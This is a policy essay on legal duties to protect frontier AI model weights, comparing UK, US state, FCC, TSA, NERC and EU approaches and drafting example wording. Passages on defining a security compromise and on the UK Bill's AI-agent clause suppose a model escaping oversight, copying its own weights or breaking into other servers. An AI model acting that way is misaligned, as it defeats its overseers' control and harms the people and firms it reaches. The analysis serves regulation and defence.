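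When a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, the duty of confidentiality should end for those weights when they are released. Until then it should apply in full, because a thief who gets the weights a month early has them before the developer has finished its safety tests and before defenders can prepare.

The exception should require a deliberate decision to release the model, made by someone with the authority to do so, so that a developer can't later describe a leak as a release. It should cover only the version released, because a company that publishes a model with safeguards may still hold an earlier version without them, or a larger model from which it made the public one.

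Some protection should also continue after a developer publishes a model. If an attacker replaces the official download with an altered copy, everyone who installs it may get a sabotaged model. The developer can still guard its distribution site and publish a digital fingerprint that lets users check their file, although it can't be responsible for what strangers do with their own copies.

A security duty is the wrong place to decide whether a developer should publish the weights of a dangerous model. If Parliament wants to restrict open release, it should do so explicitly, with a separate debate and legal test. Otherwise a regulator could interpret the security duty as a ban on publishing weights, by treating publication as the largest possible security compromise.

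### Developers and weights abroad

Model weights can be stored anywhere, whereas a telecoms network has cables and masts in the country that regulates it. A country has the most power over companies based on its territory and over copies stored there, including a foreign developer's copy in a local data centre. Its main power over other companies comes from controlling access to its customers. It can make security a condition of doing business, demand documents and independent audits, and fine a company that refuses, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American cooperation. A developer with no local customers or assets can ignore the country's rules, although the theft of that developer's weights might hurt the country just as much.

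A duty limited to domestic companies would do little in Britain. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the UK has no general-purpose developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. The same problem arose when peers voted to make it an offence to supply chatbots that promote terrorism. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would apply only to UK-based companies (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*).

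Applying the duty to foreign developers would do harm if they responded by keeping their models out of the UK. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But by her own account Britain had no power to regulate AI of the kind she is criticising, so a security duty cannot have caused the British delays. Protecting weights also takes much the same work wherever a developer's customers are, so a second country's duty mostly adds the burden of proving compliance again. The UK could reduce that burden by accepting evidence prepared for a regulator with equivalent rules. It should also request no more detail than it needs, because thieves could target a file describing a developer's defences.

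### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has been debating many of these choices in a Bill. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services and some digital companies to manage risks to the systems they depend on. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* sets out the categories of organisation covered. AI developers are not a named category, though a developer could fall into several of them.

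| Category | Limits | How a frontier developer might fall in |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services: online marketplaces, search engines, cloud computing | Medium and large providers | By selling cloud computing, as Google does |
| Managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | Medium and large providers | By managing customers' systems |
| Data centres | From 1 megawatt, or 10 if the centre serves only its owner | By running a large data centre in the UK |
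| Critical suppliers | Regulators designate them | By supplying a model on which a covered organisation depends |

The Bill's size limits exclude most managed service providers. The UK had about 11,000 in 2023, and only 1,500 to 1,700 were large enough to be covered, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). Regulators could still designate a small provider as a critical supplier. The Bill also covers firms based outside the UK if they provide the relevant services in the UK, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

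A developer in a regulated category would not necessarily have to protect its model weights. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes the existing regulations as requiring organisations to manage risks, from hacking to power cuts, to the systems they rely on to provide the regulated service. Google would have to protect the systems behind its cloud service, but it might keep its newest weights on research systems that no customer's service relies on. RAND found copies of weights in five places, and a duty tied to the regulated service clearly covers only one of them, the public service.

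The rules for data centres have a similar gap. An operator must keep its facility secure and running, but someone could log in with a developer's stolen password and copy the weights without disrupting the facility. Megawatts are also a poor measure of what needs protecting. They indicate how much computing a building can do, but a building far below the threshold can hold a few terabytes of weights on a handful of drives.

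### The attempt to bring in AI

Members of the House of Lords tried to widen the Bill in the summer of 2026. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains a proposal by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. They wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents. Kidron also proposed covering a small digital provider if the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute found that it posed a risk out of proportion to its size. Another of her amendments would have let Ofcom apply the Bill to a data centre of any capacity if an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

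The first of these amendments would have achieved more in combination with one from the government. Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed that companies deciding whether to report an incident should consider any compromised data relating to their service, not just data about its users. If AI counted as a digital service, the weights behind a chatbot would seem to be data of this kind, though weights under development still might not be.

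According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government resisted complaints that the Bill was too narrow, and some in government did not want it to become an omnibus bill. The government also rejected Clement-Jones's separate proposal for an emergency shutdown power. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

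Those are fair objections to a shutdown power, which is aimed at misuse, but they mostly don't apply to theft. Customers would keep their access to the model under a duty to protect weights. The existence of other developers doesn't make a theft harmless either, since the thief still avoids the cost of training. The government's point about foreign models would be a good objection if equally dangerous ones were free to download, because little would be left to protect. It also applies in part to British law, which could not by itself secure weights on American servers. That is a reason to design the duty around market access and cooperation with the US, and perhaps to expect less of it.

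The worry about an omnibus is more persuasive. The Bill amends a regime meant to keep services running, and stealing weights may not interrupt any service. Adding AI to the list of digital services would have covered AI companies without making their unreleased weights a protected asset. Telecoms security got its own duties and definitions in an Act about telecoms, and AI developers probably need the same.

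The government then changed course on AI agents, announcing on 12 October 2026 that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI-related risks to essential services, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment a week later to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

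Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith believes it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She adds that a developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the model's weights were published. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. On his reading, the clause would apply if an agent escaped and copied its own weights, but not if a human spy copied them. He reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both are opinion pieces, and Miller is at a company with an interest in monitoring agents.

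The Bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. It was at report stage in the Commons in May, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, and Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* later placed it at report stage in the Lords. MPs debated it again in late November, including the clause on AI agents. After the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the government still planned to pass it. If it passes, many of its reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect.

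## Wording the general duty

Parliament could reuse the main sentence of the telecoms duty, in section 105A of the *Communications Act 2003*, almost unchanged by replacing "provider" with "frontier developer". The definition of "security compromise" would need far more work, because Parliament wrote it to keep networks running and calls private, not to stop someone copying a file of model weights.

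### From networks to weights

The table adapts the telecoms definition part by part. The right-hand column is an illustration, not the text of any Bill. Each entry in that column completes the phrase "a security compromise is anything that". "The weights" means the unpublished weights that the law protects.

| Telecoms limb | What happens to it | Illustrative wording for weights |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harm to a network's availability, performance or functionality | Mostly falls away | stops a safeguard for the weights from working |
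| (b) Unauthorised access, interference or exploitation, or anything that enables these | Carries over, but names insiders and AI systems | gives any person or AI system, including an employee, a contractor or the model itself, access to the weights or use of an unreleased model beyond what the developer has authorised, or enables this |
| (c) Harm to the confidentiality of signals | Copying takes its place | creates a complete or partial copy of the weights in a place the developer has not approved, or lets someone reconstruct them |
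| (d) Loss or alteration of signals | Alteration stays, loss and accidents go | changes the weights without the developer's informed permission |
| (e) Harm to the confidentiality of stored data | Narrows | exposes data that would help someone to steal, run or rebuild the weights |
| (f) Loss or alteration of stored data | Narrows | destroys or falsifies records that would reveal a compromise |
| (g) A connected compromise in another network or service | Carries over | causes a compromise of weights that another covered developer or a custodian holds |

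Limb (a) matters in telecoms because people depend on the network. If a chatbot stops working for a day, its customers suffer but the weights are no less secure. The limb is still useful for AI developers if it protects the safeguards rather than the service. If a developer's monitoring of outgoing traffic fails over a weekend, the developer has a security problem even if nobody exploited the failure.

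Limb (b) names no attacker, so it already covers employees and arguably software, but naming both is safer. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to unauthorised modification or transfer of weights "by internal or external parties", and a court might not accept that an AI model is a party. The limb should also cover people who use valid credentials for unauthorised purposes, like the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

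The part of the duty that covers unauthorised use should not extend to ordinary misuse by customers, who constantly try to trick public chatbots into giving forbidden answers. If every successful attempt counted as a security compromise, the duty to protect weights would become a general rule about what models may produce. The illustrative wording therefore applies this part only to unreleased models.

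Copying needs its own limb because a developer whose weights are copied still has them, so nothing is "lost" in the telecoms sense. The limb should cover encrypted copies, since a thief may obtain the key later, and reconstruction of the weights from a model's answers, which RAND lists as an attack route. Training a cheaper model to imitate those answers is different because it produces new weights, so a drafter who wants to restrict it should do so separately.

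Alteration is harder to define. Training changes the weights continually, often with side effects that nobody intended. The telecoms wording on unintentional alteration would count these side effects as security compromises, so it has to be removed. But permission alone is too weak a test, because if an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, the developer permits the resulting change by training on them. The illustrative wording therefore requires *informed* permission, which a deceived developer has not given.

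Data-protection law already covers customers' records, so the limbs on stored data cover only other information, such as encryption keys, training code and access logs. Limb (g) would apply if an intruder used one developer's account at a cloud host to reach a second developer's weights, but not if a model broke into an unrelated company's servers without touching any protected weights. The second case is a different harm, which may also deserve a law.

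Most of the telecoms exclusions for policing, such as the one for blocking phones in prisons, are not needed here. The duty would still need an exclusion for warrants, and new ones for the regulator's inspections and for deliberate publication. If an intelligence agency lawfully copies weights, the warrant exclusion should cover the copying but not a later theft of the agency's copy from a developer's or contractor's premises.

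The telecoms definition doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, and the AI version should keep that, because a duty to prevent theft has to apply well before anyone is hurt. The American state laws on frontier AI use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results. A foreign agency could copy a model and keep it for two years without causing such an incident.

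### A required level of protection

Legislators and regulators have tried three ways of imposing a security duty, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. A developer leaves a publicly known software flaw unpatched for two months on a server that holds the weights of its best model, but nobody exploits the flaw.

Under a substantive duty, the law itself requires a level of protection. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for its most capable class, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article does not mention weights, but the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to model theft and to securing weights. If a regulator could show that the protection was inadequate, it could treat the two-month delay as a breach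 whatever the developer had promised. The Act does not define "adequate", and the EU relies on a Code of Practice for most of the detail.

The UK telecoms standard, "appropriate and proportionate", describes the measures a developer takes, whereas "adequate" describes the resulting protection. The two standards usually give the same result, but they can differ when the attacker is a state, because a developer may take every sensible measure and still be unable to keep the attacker out.

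California nearly adopted a substantive duty in Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections appropriate to the model's risks, expressly including risks from sophisticated attackers. After the veto, a state working group's report put "a strong emphasis on transparency and reporting", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then built its successor, SB 53, around publication requirements.

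### A duty to publish and follow

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the seventh of which is its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. The same item appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York act requires slightly more, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

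The developer with the unpatched server has broken the law if it promised in its framework to fix serious flaws within 14 days, but probably hasn't if it promised only to manage flaws "according to risk". New York's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the engrossed version of Illinois SB 315 contains a similar rule. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. Anthropic has published unusually specific security claims, and under this kind of law its lawyers have a reason to make the next ones less specific.

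A developer can also lower its standard, because all three laws let it make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of them sets a test for whether the justification is good. Developers may redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity. This is sensible, but it often prevents outsiders from judging the most important details.

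The legislative findings in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention a more demanding standard. They state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to foreseeable risks. Neither legislature turned this finding into a duty to secure weights. A drafter who wanted a substantive duty could move those words into the operative part of the law.

The word "unreleased" is another weakness. All three laws require developers to publish a model's "release date", and "release" there must include offering a model only through a service. A developer could then argue that the secret weights behind a chatbot already on sale are no longer "unreleased". The better reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them, but the word "unpublished" would have avoided the argument.

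New York originally went further. The version of its RAISE Act signed in December 2025 required a developer's published protocol to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued for this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), on the grounds that requiring reasonable protections would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards.

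The legislature then repealed that text and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July, although its framework duty does not begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using "the same core regulatory template". The main Illinois addition is an independent audit of each developer's compliance, but developers still set their own level of security.

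Developers are comfortable with this model. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* follows the same model. It would make companies publish and follow a plan for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, but none of its seven minimum requirements for the plan specifically concerns the security of weights. Anthropic's 2026 legislative proposals do address theft and sabotage.

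A publish-and-follow law is a reasonable first step because it does not require agreement on what adequate security is, produces evidence that a later law can use, and makes voluntary promises enforceable. But it cannot do much about the developers a security law most needs to reach, which are those that promise too little.

### Reading a duty into an old statute

A regulator can also look for a security duty in an existing law. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), did this after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American communications companies. On 15 January, the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reinterpreted the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA).

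Congress passed CALEA so that police could keep tapping calls as technology changed. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that interceptions within their "switching premises" happen only with lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore prevent every unauthorised interception, including those by foreign spies, and so must secure how they run their networks.

The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to comply without basic practices such as multifactor login and changing default passwords, and that failing to patch known flaws would appear to fall short. The National Law Review's *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling* (2025) described CALEA as a "hook" for additional rules. The FCC proposed such rules alongside the ruling. They would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite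 operators, to write risk-management plans and take reasonable security measures.

Two commissioners dissented. One of them, Brendan Carr, became chairman after the change of administration five days later. Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025 it rescinded the ruling and dropped the proposed rules. In an order with the same title as the original, the FCC gave several legal reasons:

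- CALEA refers to a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling covered its whole network.
- Courts have read "interception" to mean capturing communications as they travel, while measures such as password rules also protect stored data.
- The FCC could not enforce this part of CALEA directly without first making rules under it.

Whichever FCC was right about the law, the episode shows a problem that AI regulators could also face. A regulator that relies on an old statute has to defend each security measure in terms that the legislature chose for another purpose. Data-protection law, for example, requires companies to secure personal data. A regulator that used it to protect model weights would have to argue that the weights contain personal data, and a developer could contest every measure on that ground. In the case of the unpatched server, the two sides would have to argue about what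 the server stores before they could discuss the two-month delay.

A borrowed duty is also easy to remove. The FCC rescinded its ruling after ten months, by a vote that USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) reports as 2–1. A regulator can't repeal a duty set out in an Act, though enforcement may be weak.

Of the three approaches, the substantive duty is the best basis for protecting weights, with publication as a supplement. Only this duty lets a regulator challenge both a developer that promises little and a weakness that nobody foresaw. It also means the law must define how strong an attacker the developer has to be ready for, which a publish-and-follow law can leave to the developer.

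### How far a developer must go against a state

The American carriers argued that groups like Salt Typhoon have "unlimited resources" and that private companies cannot defend against them alone. RAND's view of SL5 is close to this for the most determined attacks. If a law required developers to defeat every state operation, nobody would know how to comply.

But the history of Salt Typhoon weakens the carriers' argument. The FCC acknowledges in its own order that the attackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The Record reported that Biden administration officials believed minimum practices, such as prompt patching and multifactor login for administrators, would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese". These officials were defending their own policy, and nobody can test their claim. Still, a company that leaves a known flaw unfixed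 should not escape responsibility because a state was the first to use it.

The law should therefore require developers to take reasonable security measures, whoever the attacker is. Whether a developer breached this duty would depend on whether it took those measures, not on whether a theft succeeded. The FCC did not make this distinction clearly in its January ruling, because it read CALEA as requiring carriers to prevent all unauthorised interceptions.

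The law also needs to define whose losses count in deciding what is "proportionate". In the earlier invented example, a $50 million measure would prevent an expected $200 million in losses, of which only $20 million would fall on the developer. The developer would have to adopt the measure only if the law counts everyone's losses rather than just the developer's own.

Suppose the developer could also move its research to an isolated network. This would cost $600 million, including lost research time, and cut the chance of theft by another three percentage points. Since a theft would cost $10 billion in total, the expected saving would be $300 million, and the network would be disproportionate even counting everyone's losses. But if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, raising the potential harm to others from $9 billion to $40 billion, the expected saving would be $1.23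 billion and the developer would have to build the network. The same legal test therefore requires more security as models become more dangerous, without any amendment to the Act.

Real developers and regulators won't have such numbers, because nobody knows the chance that a particular state will try to steal a particular model. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who makes the assumptions. Developers know their own systems best, but they lack classified intelligence and have an interest in assuming weak attackers. A publish-and-follow law lets Anthropic exclude from its standard the states that target it specifically, but a regulator could dispute that exclusion under a substantive duty. Courts are independent, but they would usually hear the question only after a dispute, and they have little expertise in AI or espionage.

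The best answer is to divide the decision between the government and developers. The government should state which class of attacker developers must plan for, because it has intelligence on attackers and is accountable to voters. Each developer should then choose its own measures, subject to the regulator's review and an appeal to a court or tribunal. In nuclear security, the state similarly defines a "design basis threat", the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand, and takes responsibility for threats beyond that.

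For AI, the government could begin with RAND's OC3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, and set a date for moving to OC4, the standard operations of leading state agencies. OC5 would remain a joint responsibility. The government should publish the class it chooses so that companies can plan, but it would have to keep the underlying intelligence secret. It should revise its choice as evidence about the higher levels accumulates.

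An Act could put most of this in a short clause. In judging what is proportionate, a developer would have to consider:

- the harm that a security compromise could do to anyone, not just to the developer;
- the attackers, including states, that the government has told developers to plan for;
- the cost of the measures, including delays to research.

The clause should add that lack of money does not excuse a developer from protecting dangerous weights, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The FCC criticised the January ruling for treating carriers of all sizes alike, which is a fair complaint for phone companies because a small network usually serves fewer people. A developer that can't afford to guard dangerous weights can delete them or pay a better-protected company to hold them.

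### The objection that the duty is too vague

Critics of a general duty argue that a company can't obey a rule, and a regulator can't fairly enforce one, if neither knows in advance what it requires. The FCC raised this objection when it rescinded the January ruling, calling the standard "vague and amorphous" and complaining that carriers had no guidance on which vulnerabilities to fix first or which information to protect. A company in that position may spend money on the wrong defences, or on paperwork to show that it tried to comply.

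The trade associations attacked the ruling on opposite grounds. In their joint statement, they called its requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive". Both complaints have some basis, since the ruling combined an open-ended demand to prevent every interception with a few specific practices. But the disagreement suggests that a regulated industry can object to almost any wording, and that more precision would not have satisfied everyone.

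Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, argued in her statement on the reversal that if vagueness were the real concern, the FCC should have consulted the public and given companies clearer rules. Instead, the agency withdrew the duty and relied on voluntary cooperation from carriers, which had promised faster patching, better access control and more information-sharing. The majority considered this more effective. Gomez objected that the FCC had proposed no protection standard and no way to hold companies accountable, and that nothing in the order would prevent the next attack.

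Her answer is stronger for a law with two layers, because secondary rules and a code can supply the detail that the general duty lacks. The general duty is then needed mainly for cases they miss, many of which are easy to judge. For example, a developer should know without a regulation that it shouldn't leave its best weights on a server with a default password. Ofcom's case against BT also shows that a regulator can apply such a duty, but it is only limited evidence that the general duty can work alone, because Ofcom also found a breach of a specific regulation.

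Some uncertainty will remain, especially about state attackers and new kinds of AI system. A regulator can reduce it by publishing its decisions and answering developers' questions before they build expensive systems. The regulator should also judge a developer by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

The vagueness objection is most convincing before any detailed rules exist. The UK largely avoided a period without them in telecoms, because the new general duties came fully into force only on the day the first regulations took effect.

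## Fixing preventive measures in secondary rules

Secondary rules can settle in advance some questions that a general duty leaves open, and they give inspectors specific requirements to check. But a rule can require companies to use a technique that does not work yet or soon stops working. Drafters therefore need to know which protections for model weights are understood well enough by specialists to be specified.

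### Which measures are ready

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), checks whether five established sets of security guidance, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the payment card industry, cover each of the 126 measures that RAND recommends for security levels SL2 to SL4. Several measures had no explicit standard, often because they belong to young fields such as monitoring how software interacts with model weights.

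The table applies that finding and the experience of other sectors to seven preventive measures. Its judgements are a starting point for drafters and will go out of date.

| Measure | How settled | What rules could require now |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Settled | A confidential register of every copy, its location and who answers for it |
| Limits on who and what can read weights | Settled for people, less so for software and AI agents | A short list of approved people and programs, strong login, logs, regular review |
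| Limits on outbound data | The principle is settled, the methods and numbers are not | A result to achieve, with a test |
| Hardware-protected computing | Unproven at the largest scale | A plan and progress reports |
| Staff vetting | Settled for basic checks | Checks before anyone gets access, repeated at intervals |
| Supplier controls | Settled in principle, hard to impose on large suppliers | Contract terms and a right to audit |
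| Adversarial testing | Settled for ordinary systems, new for weights | Regular tests by outsiders, including attempts to steal the weights |

The inventory should come first because most of the other rules depend on it. An inspector can't check who has access to a copy that nobody has recorded. The inventory is also cheap and unlikely to become obsolete.

Hardware-protected computing, usually called confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that uses them, so even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. New AI chips offer this, but Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had deployed it at the scale of frontier training, and that technical and operational problems remained. A rule that required it everywhere would force developers either to break the law or to slow their work for a protection that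 might fail. Mitch and colleagues recommend pilot projects and public funding first, and guidance on limiting outbound data, to be used until a formal standard exists.

Vetting is limited in a different way, because a company can check a new engineer's identity, employment history and criminal record but can't find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the engineer. Governments already screen some private workers, such as those in transport, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending this screening to AI developers. Rules can require the checks that a company can do itself, but they shouldn't hold it responsible for those that only a state can do. The researchers also found no explicit standard for vetting investors, who may have influence over a developer without logging in to its systems.

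### Two measures, each written both ways

A rule can name the steps a company must take, or name an outcome and let the company choose the steps. The wording below is illustrative.

| Measure | As a fixed step | As an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Everyone who can read the weights must log in with a password and a physical security key, and a second person must approve each session | No single person, program or stolen credential may be enough to obtain a readable copy |
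| Outbound data | No more than 20 gigabytes a day may leave through any connection from a network that holds weights | Nobody who controls one account or machine may be able to remove a usable copy within 100 days without detection |

The fixed rule on access is cheap to follow, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But it does not cover access by software. During training, programs read the weights constantly without anyone logging in, so an attacker who takes over one of those programs does not need a security key. The required outcome covers both people and programs, but to meet it, a developer has to trace every route to the weights and show that none depends on a single safeguard. Two competent inspectors could disagree about whether the developer has succeeded.

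The fixed rule for outbound data is less precise than it looks. Suppose the weights occupy 2 terabytes. At 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to remove them. If he first compresses them to a quarter of their size, at some loss of quality, he needs 25 days. If the network also has five outgoing connections, each with its own limit, he needs 5 days. The rule also obstructs legitimate work, because a popular chatbot may send out more than 20 gigabytes of answers every day. The rule would therefore need an exception for customer traffic, and a thief could hide data in that traffic.

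An outcome requirement accounts for compression and extra connections because it is based on how long a theft would take. Applying it requires expertise, since someone must decide what counts as a usable copy and estimate how likely the alarms are to work. A developer that makes both judgments itself may make them in its own favor. The requirement also misses a thief who uses two accounts, unless the rule explicitly covers that case.

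For access, the secondary rules should specify the login steps for people and set a required outcome for software. For outbound data, they should set only a required outcome and make each developer put its own numeric limits in a plan that the regulator approves and outsiders test.

### What happened to the American pipeline rules

The best-documented attempt to choose between the two styles comes from US oil and gas pipelines. In May 2021 ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's business systems. The company cut off fuel to much of the East Coast for six days while it recovered, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022).

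The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport checks, issued its first directive within three weeks. The directive required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator available at all hours, and report gaps in their security within 30 days (TSA, 2021). These were modest steps that nearly any company could take.

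The second directive, in July 2021, went much further, requiring specified protections, a contingency plan and a yearly review of the network's design by an outside firm. A press report reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange described measures on virus protection, multifactor login and the separation of networks, with deadlines from 60 to 365 days. One item required companies to change all their passwords. Operators could propose alternatives, but apparently had to do so separately for each pipeline segment.

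TSA wrote these rules under an emergency power that lets it skip public consultation. The statute, quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, also overrides any executive order that requires a cost-benefit analysis. The main check is that a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. The board ratified these rules.

The lack of consultation soon caused problems. Operators told TSA that many requirements were unworkable in their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). Bracewell's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Directive for Critical Pipeline and LNG Facilities* explains that the 2021 rules were geared more to office computers than to operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps and valves. Unlike an office laptop,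 a valve controller may not be able to restart for an update without stopping the flow of fuel.

TSA relaxed the deadlines for installing updates on office systems in December 2021, but companies kept requesting exceptions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Cybersecurity directives being modified for oil, gas pipelines* reported more than 280 requests, and by July 2022 FCW reported more than 380, citing a TSA fact sheet. TSA had to add staff to process them, as Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022) describes. By then, the agency was in effect using exceptions to write a separate rule for each company.

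It rewrote the directive on 21 July 2022. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), the official account by the Department of Homeland Security, lists four outcomes that replaced the fixed measures:

- separate the networks, so that the pipeline can keep running safely if the office systems are compromised;
- control access to critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously and correct anomalies;
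- install security updates in good time, in an order that reflects the risk.

The department's main reasons for the change were that operators could choose measures that suited their own systems and adopt new technology without waiting for TSA to amend the rules. The security objectives stayed the same.

The directive kept a good deal of detail, listing issues under each outcome that an operator must address. Industrial Cyber's *Network segmentation, MFA among cybersecurity measures laid down in TSA Security Directive* quotes, for example, an access requirement for multifactor login or other controls that reduce the risk by a comparable amount. Each operator also had to write an implementation plan, get TSA to approve it and then follow it, which made the operator's own choices binding.

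The transition is worth copying because it left no operator without rules. The old fixed measures stayed in force for each operator until TSA approved its plan, as Bracewell notes. The weak point was TSA's capacity. Operators had 90 days to submit a plan, but TSA had no deadline for reviewing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022).

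In the 2023 renewal, TSA (2023) required operators to test and evaluate the plans they had written, which the first set of outcomes had not required. By 2024 TSA intended to replace the directives with permanent regulations, but Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) shows that the emergency series was still in effect in September 2025, more than four years after the attack.

The exceptions are the most useful evidence for AI. Frontier developers run different chips, clouds and software, so a long list of uniform steps would probably produce a similarly large number of requests for exceptions. There are also few of these developers, so a regulator could realistically approve each one's plan. The fixed rules still had some value, because they gave operators something to start on while TSA learned how pipelines worked. A regulator new to AI may also need to start with fixed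 rules, but with a shorter list.

### Detailed rules that lasted

Fixed steps can last when companies have helped to write them, as in the North American electricity industry. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to run a system of voluntary standards. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not follow them. NERC asked for legal powers, and after a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC drafts the standards and a federal regulator approves them.

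The security standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or NERC CIP. Utilities classify their computer systems as high, medium or low impact on the grid, and the strictest measures apply to the top two classes. Many of these measures set numerical requirements. A utility must assess new security updates at least every 35 days, then within another 35 days install the relevant ones or write a dated plan to reduce the risk some other way. When someone leaves, it must remove their remote and physical access within 24 hours. It must check the last seven years of criminal records for people with access to important systems, and repeat the check every seven years.

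The rules on leavers and background checks would transfer to model weights almost word for word. They concern people, whose behaviour changes more slowly than technology. The rule on updates resembles the UK telecoms regulation that allows a longer delay if someone senior records the decision. Both set a deadline but allow documented exceptions, which probably explains why they have caused less trouble than TSA's first version.

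The drawback of industry drafting is that companies tend to write rules they can already meet. A 2019 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the standards did not fully cover the best practices that a leading standards organisation recommends.

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. It lists ten subjects that the measures must cover, including incident handling, supply chains, encryption, staff security and multifactor login. The directive leaves the details to national law for most sectors, but the European Commission set them for cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers and some other digital companies in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, adopted in October 2024.

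That regulation has a long technical annex, but many of its requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A company that relies on one of these phrases to leave out a measure must document its reasons comprehensibly. This takes the regulator far less work than approving every plan in advance, since an inspector can ask for the reasons later. The risk is that nobody reads them until after an incident. The rules cover cloud companies that store weights for AI developers, but they concern the security of the cloud service and do not single out weights for protection.

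### The EU Code of Practice

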